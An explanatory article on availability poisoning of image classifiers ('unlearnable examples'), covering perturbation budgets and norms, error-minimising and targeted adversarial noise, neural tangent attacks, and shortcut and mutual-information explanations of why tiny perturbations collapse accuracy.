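# Availability poisoning of image classifiers: how the size of the perturbation trades protection against image utility

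## What is an availability attack on training images, and what is a perturbation budget?

An availability attack alters a machine-learning model's training data so that the model performs badly on ordinary inputs in general. With photographs, this usually means adding a faint pattern to every image before it is published. People should not notice the pattern, but it should make any classifier trained on the images inaccurate. Security researchers first studied such tampering as sabotage. More recently, several groups have proposed it as protection, since it might let people post photographs without giving web scrapers usable training data.

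An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "frog" or "truck". Most of the classifiers in this research are deep neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. To train a network, a developer feeds it a *training set* of labelled images and adjusts the parameters in many small steps to lower the *loss*, a number that is high when the network gives the right label little probability. The developer then evaluates the network on a *test set* of images that were not used in training. The network's *clean test accuracy* is the share of unaltered test images that it labels correctly. Whoever perturbed the training images wants this accuracy to be low.

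Researchers mostly test availability attacks on a few public datasets. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training images of animals and vehicles in ten classes, and CIFAR-100 has the same number of training images in 100 classes. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains digits cropped from photographs of houses. ImageNet has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and many groups use only a subset because training on all of it takes so much computation. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) uses the first 100 classes. Its results for ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, show roughly how well a classifier does on each dataset when the images are unmodified.

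| Dataset | Classes | Usual image size in pixels | Clean test accuracy of ResNet-18 (Huang and colleagues) | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 10 | 32×32 | 96.02% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32×32 | 94.77% | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 32×32 | 70.96% | 1% |
| ImageNet subset | 100 | 224×224 | 60.42% | 1% |

The ImageNet figure comes from training on only a fifth of the subset; the same network reached 76.52% in a second series of runs. The last column matters when reading results because 10% accuracy is chance level on CIFAR-10 but ten times chance level on CIFAR-100.

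### Backdoors and adversarial examples

The word "availability" comes from computer security, where it means that people can use a system when they need it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks on machine learning by their goal, and its availability class covers poisoning that degrades a model's performance on all inputs.

A backdoor attack also tampers with training data but doesn't reduce general accuracy. In the first one, from 2017, the attackers added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels of those images to a class of their choice. The resulting classifier works normally on images without the patch but returns the chosen class for images with it. NIST points out that the attacker must therefore be able to alter test data as well as training data. Huang and colleagues reject backdoors as a way to keep photographs out of a commercial model because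 the company would still get a classifier that works on clean images.

Adversarial examples are made after training, when the network's parameters are fixed. The attacker looks for a small change to one input that makes the network misclassify it. In *Learning to Confuse*, Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019) regard their training-time perturbations as analogous to adversarial examples, except that an adversarial example involves no game between two parties, because the classifier does not change. Much of the vocabulary of availability attacks, including the term "budget", comes from research on adversarial examples.

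The availability attacks discussed here are also "clean-label", meaning that a picture of a frog still looks like a frog and is still labelled "frog". This makes ordinary data cleaning ineffective. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) observe in *Better Safe Than Sorry* that the perturbed images keep their effect even if experts check every label. Detecting the perturbed images does not help much either when every image is perturbed, because filtering them out leaves nothing to train on.

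### Attack or protection

Researchers call perturbing training images an attack or a defence depending on whose side they take. Tao and colleagues want to protect companies that collect data from untrusted sources, and cite a survey of 28 organisations whose practitioners feared data poisoning more than other attacks on machine learning. They therefore call whoever perturbs the images the attacker and whoever trains on them the defender. Huang and colleagues worry about personal photographs that end up in commercial models without consent, so their defender is the one who perturbs. Likewise, the "attacker" in *Unlearnable Faces* (2026) is the trainer. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, speak of a poisoner and a victim, although the poisoner they have in mind is a social media company that alters its users' pictures before displaying them. This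 would spoil the pictures for scrapers, while the company would keep the competitive advantage of holding the originals.

*A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls the perturbation a defence and any method for learning from the images despite it an attack, which it describes as the conventional consensus. It adds that the same perturbation can also count as an attack on learning, depending on the situation and the user's intent. Another survey, *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), calls the owner of the image the protector and notes that this inverts the classical usage. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) lists unlearnable examples, availability attacks, perturbative availability poisons, generalization attacks and delusive attacks as names for the same technique.

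The mathematics is the same under every name. Here, the *protector* is the party that perturbs the images, and the *trainer* is the party that collects them and trains on them. These terms don't imply approval or disapproval of either party. An *unlearnable example* is a correctly labelled training image to which the protector has added a small perturbation.

The protector can alter the images only once, before release. The protector does not control the training and, in the usual set-up, does not know which network or training procedure the trainer will use. Perturbations computed on the protector's own network, the *surrogate model*, must therefore work on the trainer's unknown network. The trainer controls everything after release and may compress the images, filter them or train in some unusual way, but many experiments begin with a trainer who uses the images unaltered.

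In most experiments the protector perturbs the entire training set, which is realistic for a platform that handles every upload but hardly for one person with a photo album. Huang and colleagues assume a protector who can reach only part of the data, but they perturb all of it in their main comparisons. If some images remain clean, the trainer can learn from those. Fowl and colleagues found that models trained on such mixtures did about as well as models trained on the clean images alone. A lone protector therefore cannot expect to ruin a large model, only to make their own pictures useless for training it. This may be enough in face recognition, because each person is a class. When Fowl and colleagues perturbed only the pictures of the people they wanted to protect, accuracy on those people fell from 86% to 8%.

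### From support vector machines to unlearnable examples

According to NIST, the first known poisoning attack dates from 2006 and misled a program that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. In 2008, an attack on spam filters used spam full of words that occur in legitimate mail, so that the retrained filter began to block legitimate mail.

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, turned poisoning into an optimisation problem. A support vector machine is an older, simpler classifier that separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. The attackers copied one training image, gave the copy the wrong label, and then changed its pixels step by step in whichever direction most increased the classifier's errors on a separate validation set, recomputing the classifier after each step. In tests on pairs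 of handwritten digits, with 100 training images per run, adding a single poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%.

Biggio and colleagues did not try to hide the change. The image grew visibly more like the other digit (the foot of a 7 straightened until it resembled a 1), and its label was wrong from the start. Instead, they kept the number of poisoned images small.

Feng and colleagues reversed the restriction in 2019 with DeepConfuse, which alters every training image, but only slightly, and leaves the labels unchanged. One network generates the perturbations while a second stands in for the trainer's classifier. On CIFAR-10, they changed each colour value by at most 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1, and accuracy on clean test images fell from 77.28% to 28.77%. On a small ImageNet task, telling bulbuls from jellyfish, they allowed changes of up to 0.1, and accuracy fell from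 88.5% to 54.2%, little better than chance.

Two years later, Huang and colleagues introduced the term "unlearnable examples" and made protecting personal data the main purpose. They changed each colour value by at most 8/255, about the same limit as DeepConfuse used on CIFAR-10. When each image had its own perturbation, ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.77% to 19.93%. Their stated aim was a network that does no better than guessing, which they achieved on SVHN (8.22%), but accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still about twice the guessing rate. Although Li and colleagues date the field from Huang and colleagues' paper, the protective motive is a little older. Feng and colleagues had already imagined an organisation that releases internal data for peer assessment or academic research but does not want the recipient to build a good model from it.

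### The two-level problem

Fowl and colleagues give a clean statement of what the protector is trying to do. Let the training set consist of images $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$, and let $\delta_i$ be the perturbation added to image $x_i$. Write $F(x;\theta)$ for the output of a network with parameters $\theta$, $L$ for the loss, and $\mathcal{D}$ for the distribution from which ordinary images and their labels come. The protector wants to solve

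$$\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(F(x;\theta(\delta)),\,y)\big]$$

subject to

$$\theta(\delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),\,y_i)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every } i.$$

The second line describes the trainer, who doesn't know about the perturbations and picks the parameters that best fit the perturbed images. These parameters depend on the perturbations, so they are written $\theta(\delta)$. The first line describes the protector, who chooses the perturbations so that the resulting network has a high loss on clean images. This is called a bi-level problem because one optimisation sits inside the other. The labels $y_i$ stay unchanged. Tao and colleagues build that rule into their measure of distance by making the distance infinite if any label changes.

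*Reversible Unlearnable Examples* (2026) still states this formulation in a single sentence, but the problem is hard to solve. To find out whether a slightly different $\delta_i$ would work better, the protector would in principle have to retrain the network. For a support vector machine, Biggio and colleagues could calculate how the solution shifts when one training point moves. For a deep network, the protector would have to trace the effect of each perturbation through the whole training run, which Fowl and colleagues call intractable. Practical methods therefore solve an easier problem. The one Huang and colleagues write down even has a minimum at both levels, and it is better read as a recipe for making perturbations than as a statement of their purpose.

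The last condition, $\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon$, is the *perturbation budget*. It applies to each image separately, so changing one photograph less does not allow the protector to change another more. Without this limit the problem would be trivial, because the protector could replace every photograph with a grey rectangle. No trainer would learn anything from the rectangles, but they would not be worth posting either. At $\varepsilon=0$, the photographs are unchanged and therefore unprotected.

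The choice of $\varepsilon$ has to reconcile two demands, which Li and colleagues call unlearnability and imperceptibility. Zhang and colleagues label the corresponding conditions in their formula "protection" and "utility". Huang and colleagues give the example of a selfie that should teach a network nothing but still be free of obvious visual defects, so that its owner can use it as a profile picture. In the formula, protection is the quantity that the protector maximises, while usefulness to a viewer appears only as a cap on distance. Any perturbation within $\varepsilon$ counts as harmless, and any perturbation beyond it is forbidden. Since every perturbation that fits a small budget also fits a larger one, a larger budget can never make the best achievable protection worse. The reason for keeping $\varepsilon$ small therefore has to come from the people who use the images, because the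 formula doesn't provide one.

### Measuring the change

A computer usually stores each pixel of a colour image as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. Dividing by 255 puts them on a scale from 0 to 1. An image $h$ pixels high and $w$ pixels wide is then a list of $3hw$ numbers, and so is a perturbation. A norm condenses that list into a single size. Researchers use mainly these:

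$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_j|\delta_j|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j\delta_j^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_0=\#\{j:\delta_j\ne 0\}.$$

The L∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single value. Under an L∞ budget of 8/255, a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and every other value in the image may also change by up to 8 at the same time. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe it as a maximum budget for each pixel, with no limit on how many pixels change. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the summed squares of the changes, and it can stay small when many values change a little. L0, which is not strictly a norm, counts changes. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) explains that it limits how many pixels may change but not by how much. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once even if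 all three of its colour values differ, while other authors count each value separately.

Take a CIFAR-10 image, which has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and suppose the protector uses the whole L∞ budget by moving every value up or down by exactly 8/255, or about 0.0314. The L2 length of this perturbation is

$$\sqrt{3072\times(8/255)^2}=\frac{8}{255}\times\sqrt{3072}\approx 0.0314\times 55.4\approx 1.74,$$

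which is the greatest L2 length that the budget permits. All 1,024 pixels have changed. Now suppose instead that the protector turns one black pixel white and leaves the rest alone. Three values change by 1 each, so the L2 length is √3, or about 1.73. By the L2 norm the two perturbations are practically equal in size. By L∞ the white pixel is about 32 times over the budget, and by L0 it is a thousand times smaller than the faint pattern.

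L2 length also depends on resolution, so an L2 budget means little without the image size. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and changing each by 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 12.2, seven times as much as before, although no value has moved any further.

Most of the early work uses L∞ with ε = 8/255, which Fowl and colleagues describe as standard practice on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Huang and colleagues justify it by saying that, according to previous studies of adversarial examples, people cannot perceive noise below this level. Small changes matter in that research because an adversarial example is only interesting if a person would still read the image correctly. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) gave a one-step method for computing perturbations under an L∞ limit and illustrated it with an "imperceptibly small" change to an ImageNet photograph. In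 *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) wanted the set of allowed perturbations to capture perceptual similarity. They adopted the L∞ limit as a natural notion already in use and left more comprehensive ones to future research. Carlini and Wagner wrote that no distance metric matches human perception perfectly and declined to say which was best. Their test-time attack fooled one ImageNet network by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a step of 1/255.

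Researchers studying availability attacks adopted both the norm and the customary limit. They also adopted the assumption that a photograph is still the same photograph to anyone who looks at it if no colour value changes by more than 8/255.

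## How can a change too small to notice make accuracy collapse?

A change of 8/255 does little harm by itself. When Fowl and colleagues added random noise of that size to every CIFAR-10 training image, ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images fell only from 94.56% to 90.52%. When they used noise computed to lower accuracy, with the same maximum size, ResNet-18 reached only 6.25%. Since the size limit is the same, the damage must come from how the small changes combine across pixels and images.

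### Error-minimising noise

Huang and colleagues reasoned from the way a network learns. An image alters the parameters only to the extent that the network still gets it wrong, so an image whose loss is already near zero teaches almost nothing. They therefore looked for noise that lowers the loss, which is the reverse of an adversarial example, and called it error-minimising noise. In the notation of the two-level problem, they solve

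$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),\,y_i).$$

Here θ denotes the parameters of the protector's surrogate model, an untrained ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, the procedure for "sample-wise" noise, which differs from image to image, is as follows.

1. Train the surrogate for ten steps on the images with their current noise.
2. Hold the surrogate fixed. For each image, work out for every colour value whether raising or lowering it would reduce the loss, and move the value by 0.8/255 in that direction. Do this 20 times.
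3. After each move, clip any value that has strayed more than 8/255 from the original.
4. Measure the surrogate's error on the perturbed training images. If it is 1% or more, go back to the first step.

Step 2 uses only the sign of the gradient, so every colour value moves by the same amount, regardless of how much it affects the loss. Twenty moves of 0.8/255 add up to 16/255, enough to carry a value from one edge of its budget to the other. Huang and colleagues deliberately keep the number of training steps low, at ten. A well-trained surrogate would presumably already have a low loss on the original photographs, leaving little for the noise to reduce.

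Noise can also be "class-wise", a single pattern that all images of a class share. The procedure is the same as for sample-wise noise, except that each image contributes one adjustment to the shared pattern, a fifth of the training set is enough to compute it, and the loop stops at 10% error. Sample-wise noise takes about 60% as much computation as an ordinary training run, and class-wise noise about 10%.

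It was sample-wise noise that brought ResNet-18 down to 19.93% on CIFAR-10. Class-wise noise did slightly better, at 16.42%. The surrogate does not have to match the trainer's network. Sample-wise noise computed on ResNet-18 brought the deeper ResNet-50 down to 18.89% and DenseNet-121, which has a different design, to 20.25%. The older VGG-11 kept 29.00%. With more classes the shared patterns did much better than the individual ones: on CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 reached 3.95% with class-wise noise and 14.81% with sample-wise noise. (For ImageNet, Huang and colleagues doubled the budget to 16/255, so those results are not evidence about 8/255.)

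As controls, they also tried random noise and "error-maximising" noise, which is ordinary adversarial noise made with 20 signed-gradient steps that raise the loss. Neither hurt the network much when each image had its own noise. Both did when all the images in a class shared the same noise, but only after about the fifteenth pass through the data, so a trainer who stopped before then would have kept a usable classifier. Error-minimising noise held accuracy below 23% throughout training, whether it was applied per image or per class.

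A random pattern has no connection with frogs or trucks and does not lower the loss of an untrained network. It harms the classifier only when all frog images carry one pattern and all truck images another. Huang and colleagues noticed this and explained the effect of class-wise noise by its correlation with the label. For sample-wise noise, they kept the original explanation that the network ignores images with low error, because they saw no explicit correlation between the individual patterns and the labels, though later work found one.

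### Perturbing towards a wrong class

Fowl and colleagues obtained the 6.25% with error-maximising noise, the kind that had failed for Huang and colleagues. They train a surrogate on clean images, freeze it at parameters $\theta^*$, and then compute adversarial examples for the entire training set with 250 signed-gradient steps. The images keep their correct labels. In the simpler, untargeted version the perturbation just raises the loss. In the targeted version, which later papers call targeted adversarial poisoning, it pushes each class towards one particular wrong class:

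$$\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} L(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta^*),\,g(y_i)),$$

where $g$ assigns every class a different one. On CIFAR-10 they shifted the class number by three, so that to the surrogate all cats looked like frogs and all frogs like trucks.

Untargeted and targeted noise worked about equally well on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 6.25% and 7.25% respectively. On the full ImageNet, targeted noise worked far better. ResNet-18 reached 66.56% accuracy with clean training data, 36.63% with untargeted noise and 1.45% with targeted noise. Fowl and colleagues suggest that untargeted perturbations end up concentrated in a few of the 1,000 classes, so they no longer help to tell the labels apart and the trainer's network doesn't use them.

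An accuracy of 6.25% is below the 10% expected from guessing, so the network learned something systematic and wrong. Fowl and colleagues' experiments indicate what it was. The trained network fitted 99.99% of the perturbed images but recognised only 6.16% of the same images without the noise. Its mistakes followed the map $g$ in reverse. After training on dogs perturbed towards "cat", it classified clean cats as dogs. When the researchers relabelled each perturbed image with the class that the surrogate predicted for it, clean test accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.69%. The perturbations therefore contain visual evidence for a class, faint to a person but useful to a network, and the trainer's labels teach the network to associate that evidence with the wrong class.

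The perturbation computed in 250 steps succeeded where the one computed in 20 failed because more steps aim it better. They do not make it larger, since clipping keeps it within 8/255. In Fowl and colleagues' results for ResNet-18, accuracy fell steadily as the number of steps grew, from 76.35% with a one-step method to 16.53% with 50 steps, 9.87% with 100 and 6.25% with 250. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* also attributes the difference to the step count. A few steps may push an image just across the surrogate's boundary with a neighbouring class, which is all that a test-time attack needs, without building up features that a new network would learn from scratch.

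The step count may not be the full explanation, since fifty steps already did most of the damage. Fowl and colleagues report that some of their untargeted datasets worked much worse than others, apparently because the random starting point determines which wrong class an image is pushed into. They say the figures they quote are for one of the better datasets. Huang and colleagues' noise was also untargeted, so an unlucky starting point could have contributed to its failure.

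### Neural tangent generalisation attacks

Both methods avoid the two-level problem by solving something easier. Yuan and Wu (2021), in *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, stay closer to the original and simplify the network instead. Their starting point is a theoretical result about very wide networks. As the width grows, Yuan and Wu explain, a first-order expansion around the initial parameters $\theta_0$ becomes a good approximation of the trained network:

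$$F(x;\theta)\approx F(x;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta F(x;\theta_0)^{\top}(\theta-\theta_0).$$

The right-hand side is linear in the parameters, and for linear models, formulas give the outcome of training. The "neural tangent kernel" in the name is the matrix that appears in them. The protector can use these formulas to estimate how a perturbation would change the trained network's predictions on clean images, without retraining it.

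Yuan and Wu's attack cut accuracy from 99% to 15% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and from 92% to 33% on CIFAR-10, but only from 99% to 72% on a two-class ImageNet task. Researchers now use it mainly as a point of comparison. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (Hapuarachchi and Xiong, 2026) reports that several newer methods protected data better. Four other groups that tested Yuan and Wu's attack with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 report accuracies of 23%, 30%, 33% and 41%, so a gap of ten points between two methods in different papers may mean little.

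### Shortcuts

One method lowers the loss, another raises it, and the third approximates the whole training run, yet they produce the same collapse. This led Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, to look for a property that the perturbations share. They separated the noise from the images, gave each piece of noise the label of its image, and trained a linear classifier on it. This simplest kind of classifier multiplies each colour value by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Trained on the clean CIFAR-10 images, it fitted only 49.9% of them. It fitted 100% of the error-minimising noise, neural tangent noise, targeted adversarial noise and DeepConfuse noise, and 91.5% of the untargeted adversarial noise.

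The sample-wise patterns thus differ from image to image but still fall into groups by class that flat boundaries can separate, although none of the methods is designed to produce this separation. Yu and colleagues connect it with shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the training labels, is easier to learn than the real content, and is absent at test time. For example, a network may recognise cows by the grass behind them and fail when the grass is missing. It was not obvious that a network would use the perturbation in the same way, because the perturbation is invisible and overlays the whole image, whereas grass is plainly visible and lies next to the cow.

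To test this, Yu and colleagues made noise that contained only the shortcut. They assigned each class a corner of a high-dimensional cube, scattered random points around each corner, turned each point into an image made of 8×8-pixel blocks, and scaled it down to an L2 length of √d × 6/255, where d is the number of colour values. On CIFAR-10 this length is about 1.30, less than the 1.74 that an L∞ budget of 8/255 permits. The method uses only the photographs' labels and needs no surrogate model or optimisation. A ResNet-18 trained on images with this noise reached 13.54% test accuracy. The noise took less than three seconds to generate, while error-minimising noise took nearly an hour on the same machine.

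An experiment by Huang and colleagues fits the idea that the noise works as a tag, since if it does, its source should not matter. They computed class-wise noise from ImageNet pictures and added it to the CIFAR-10 classes that looked most like those pictures, so that horses carried a pattern computed from zebras. Accuracy fell to around 10%.

Yu and colleagues conclude that linear separability is sufficient for an availability attack, but it was not sufficient in one of their own tests. When they drew each pixel of the noise separately instead of in blocks, the noise was still separable, but accuracy stayed high. Standard training randomly shifts and mirrors each image, and such fine-grained noise apparently does not survive this, while coarse blocks do. The shortcut must therefore also be recognisable after the trainer has altered the image.

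### A worked example

A small calculation shows how a weak signal can displace a strong one. Suppose a linear classifier sorts images into two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, using two measurements. The content measurement $c$ is the strong signal. It is +3 or −3, and its sign matches the class in three images out of four. The pattern measurement $p$ is weak, and in unaltered images it is +0.3 or −0.3 at random, regardless of class. The protector adds $y$ to $p$ in every training image, so its size becomes 0.7 or 1.3 and its sign always matches the class.

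The classifier computes the score $w_c c+w_p p$ and decides by its sign. Both weights start at zero, and training lowers half the squared difference between score and label by gradient descent with a step size of 0.1. Averaged over the training set, each step is

$$w_c\leftarrow w_c+0.1\,(1.5-9w_c-1.5w_p),\qquad w_p\leftarrow w_p+0.1\,(1-1.5w_c-1.09w_p).$$

| Training step | Content weight | Pattern weight | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on clean images |
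|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.150 | 0.100 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 0.140 | 0.226 | 75% | 75% |
| 8 | 0.098 | 0.457 | 100% | 75% |
| 15 | 0.062 | 0.652 | 100% | 50% |
| Limit | 0.018 | 0.893 | 100% | 50% |

The classifier relies on the content at first, because it is the stronger signal. But the content doesn't predict the label of one training image in four, and the pattern does. As the classifier relies more on the pattern, training shrinks the content weight, because it worsens the score on those images. By step 8, the pattern lets the classifier fit the whole training set. Clean images lack the pattern, but its weight remains and now multiplies random values of ±0.3. From step 15 on, these weighted values outweigh the content, and the classifier's predictions are no better than chance.

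The table leaves out an advantage of real perturbations, which is that a linear classifier adds up small shifts across all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image. If each value moves by 8/255 following one fixed pattern, the shifts add up to 1.74, measured along that pattern. If the signs are random, the shifts mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.03. Both perturbations look like faint noise to a viewer, but the first is more than fifty times as strong to the classifier. With 1.74 in place of 1 in the example, the pattern weight is ahead from the first step, the classifier fits the training set by step 2, and clean accuracy drops to 50% at step 7.

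Researchers have seen the same pattern in actual training. Ye, Su and Qian (2025), in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, trained a single-layer classifier on artificial data with a shortcut added, and found that its parameters first approached the right solution and then gradually moved away. This also explains why stopping early helps against some kinds of noise. *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* (2022) measured how soon the training loss fell below 0.5 for a range of perturbations, and found that the sooner it did, the lower the network's peak clean accuracy. One perturbation was seven times less effective if training ended at the eighth pass.

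### How well the shortcut account holds up

Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, repeated the separability test on more kinds of noise and found an exception. A linear classifier could fit only 39.58% of autoregressive noise, which a fixed formula generates from neighbouring pixels, compared with 53.88% of the clean images. Training on images with this noise still reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 13.77%, so a perturbation can work without being linearly separable. The exception is narrow, because a two-layer convolutional network can separate autoregressive noise by class. The researchers suggest that "simple" describes effective perturbations better than "linearly separable". A shortcut needs to be easy for the network being trained to learn, and convolutional networks can easily learn some patterns that a weighted sum of pixels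 cannot express.

In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether networks trained on perturbed images had learned anything about the pictures, since the shortcut account might lead one to expect that they had not. They kept every layer of the trained networks except the last, which they retrained on 5,000 clean images. A network with random parameters reached 35.97% accuracy this way, so a result well above that suggests useful features in the earlier layers. In a third experiment, they removed the shortcut from the data. They trained a linear classifier on the perturbed images, removed the ten directions in pixel space that it relied on from every image, and trained ResNet-18 on what was left. They call this method orthogonal projection.

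| Noise on the CIFAR-10 training set | Normal training | Best result after retraining the last layer | Training after orthogonal projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, class-wise | 10.03% | 66.79% | 90.37% |
| Error-minimising, class-wise | 14.49% | 34.09% | 89.98% |
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 24.56% | 39.56% | 65.17% |
| Neural tangent | 40.78% | 57.12% | 82.21% |
| Autoregressive | 13.77% | 58.73% | 13.03% |
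| Targeted adversarial | 7.96% | 69.99% | 14.74% |

For class-wise noise, the last column is close to proof that ten directions out of 3,072 carried the entire effect. Projection lowers accuracy even on clean images, from 94.37% to 90.16%, so a network that reaches 90% after projection has lost practically nothing to the noise. Projection also restored most of the accuracy lost to Yu and colleagues' synthetic noise, raising it from 25.75% to 87.99%. It had no effect on autoregressive noise and little on targeted adversarial noise. The result for targeted adversarial noise is harder to explain, because a linear classifier separates that noise perfectly once it is isolated from the images. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues point out that the trainer has only the sum of image and noise, and that a linear classifier has much more trouble finding the noise there.

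The middle column shows that low test accuracy does not prove that the network has learned nothing. For some kinds of noise, the best figure came from a network saved early in training. This fits the worked example, in which the network learns content first and then the shortcut. With targeted adversarial noise, the useful features kept improving until training ended. Error-minimising noise gave the protector the best results, and its class-wise form left the network slightly worse than one with random parameters.

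The threat to privacy that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues see in these results looks modest in practice, at least on CIFAR-10. A trainer who has 5,000 clean images could train on those alone, and Fowl and colleagues got 82.30% that way, better than any figure in the middle column. The experiment is more valuable as evidence about the mechanism. Its results are consistent with the shortcut deciding the network's answers, but not with the network ignoring everything else.

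### Explanations from 2025 and 2026

*Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, published in January 2026, takes the shortcut account as a design principle. Its surrogate is a linear classifier trained on the clean images. The perturbation then has to satisfy two conditions at once, which the method combines in a single loss:

$$\lambda\,L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(f_{\mathrm{lin}}(\delta),\,y\big)+(1-\lambda)\,L_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_{\mathrm{lin}}(x-\delta),\,\text{uniform}\big),\qquad \lambda=0.9.$$

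The first term is small when the linear classifier can predict the correct label from the perturbation alone. The second is small when the classifier assigns equal probability to every class after the perturbation has been subtracted from the image. The published image is $x-\delta$, and the network is supposed to learn to associate the label with the negative of the pattern. With perturbations limited to 8/255, ResNet-18's accuracy fell to 12.77% on CIFAR-10 and 2.11% on CIFAR-100, so fooling a deep network evidently doesn't require a deep surrogate. The CIFAR-10 perturbations took 40 seconds to compute, compared with about 11 hours for targeted adversarial noise.

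The same paper directly tests whether networks respond to the noise. The researchers added perturbations from the training set to unrelated clean test images and checked whether the network predicted the class that each perturbation came from. It did so for 96.36% of images with the researchers' own noise, 99.52% with autoregressive noise and 88.49% with neural tangent noise, but only 17.97% with robust error-minimising noise, a variant designed to withstand adversarial training. That last kind of noise must depend in some way on the image underneath, so it is more than a simple tag.

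*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* proposes a more general mechanism, in which unlearnable examples make a deep network behave like a linear one, which is too simple to learn real content. The evidence is indirect. The researchers treat a larger loss of accuracy under the one-step attack from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* as a sign of greater linearity, because that attack works when networks are nearly linear around each image. They trained networks on half clean and half perturbed data and compared them with networks trained on the clean half alone. For all eight kinds of noise, an attack of size 1/255 lowered accuracy by 9.6 to 25.4 percentage points more in the networks trained on mixed data.

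This shows that unlearnable examples make networks more fragile, but it is doubtful that it shows a loss of capacity. Before the attack, the mixed network trained with the paper's own noise had 89.73% clean accuracy, slightly more than its counterpart's 87.69%, so it had not become too simple to classify photographs. Fragility can also have causes other than linearity. Targeted adversarial noise, which gave the largest difference at 1/255, trains the network to respond to the faint features that such attacks manipulate.

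Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, doubt that linear shortcuts are the main explanation. If they were, the poisoning should harm linear classifiers most. But linear classifiers trained on unlearnable CIFAR-10 images still score above 30% on clean test images, while deep networks fall to 10%. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because linear classifiers do badly on CIFAR-10 even without poisoning and have much less accuracy to lose. Still, Zhu and colleagues found that across six networks of increasing depth, the deeper ones lost more accuracy, which the shortcut account does not predict by itself.

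Their alternative uses mutual information, a measure of how much one random quantity reveals about another:

$$I(A;B)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

Here $p(a,b)$ is the probability that $A$ has the value $a$ while $B$ has the value $b$ (for continuous quantities, an integral replaces the sum). If the two are independent, $p(a,b)$ equals $p(a)\,p(b)$, so every logarithm is zero and so is the total. Zhu and colleagues apply this measure to the features (the numbers that reach a network's last layer) of clean images and their perturbed versions. If the two sets of features are nearly independent, what the network learns from one will not help it with the other. In a linear classifier the features are the pixels, and a small perturbation budget keeps clean and perturbed pixels closely related. In a deep network each layer can amplify the difference left by the one before,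 so a change of 8/255 at the input may become a large one at the last layer. This link between a network's depth and the harm done by a tiny perturbation is probably the account's most useful contribution.

The measurements only partly support this explanation. Estimated mutual information is 0.712 for clean data, 0.675 with random noise, 0.640 with error-minimising noise and 0.587 with adversarial noise. Across ten kinds of noise, the rankings by lost information and by lost accuracy have a correlation of 0.78. But random noise and the researchers' own method, at opposite ends of the rankings, both fit the trend perfectly. For the eight attacks in between, the same figures give a correlation of only 0.57. For example, autoregressive noise removes more information than adversarial noise but reduces accuracy less.

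Zhu and colleagues provide better evidence by using the idea to design noise. They prove that, under certain assumptions, mutual information must be low if the features of perturbed images vary little within each class. They then optimise the noise so that features are nearly parallel within a class but not between classes. ResNet-18 reached 9.95% accuracy with this noise, the lowest of all the methods they compared. This result does not seem to refute the shortcut account, because noise that gives all frogs one set of features and all trucks another is also a shortcut, though in the network's later layers rather than in the pixels.

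Ye and colleagues study the training process instead of the finished network. For each layer, they measure how much the training loss can change if the layer's parameters shift by a small fixed distance, which they call sharpness-aware learnability. A low value means that small changes to the layer's parameters barely affect the loss. On CIFAR-10, most layers had lower values when networks were trained on unlearnable examples than when they were trained on clean data, and the values kept falling as training continued. Low values may well be a consequence rather than a cause, because a network that has already fitted a shortcut has hardly any loss left to change.

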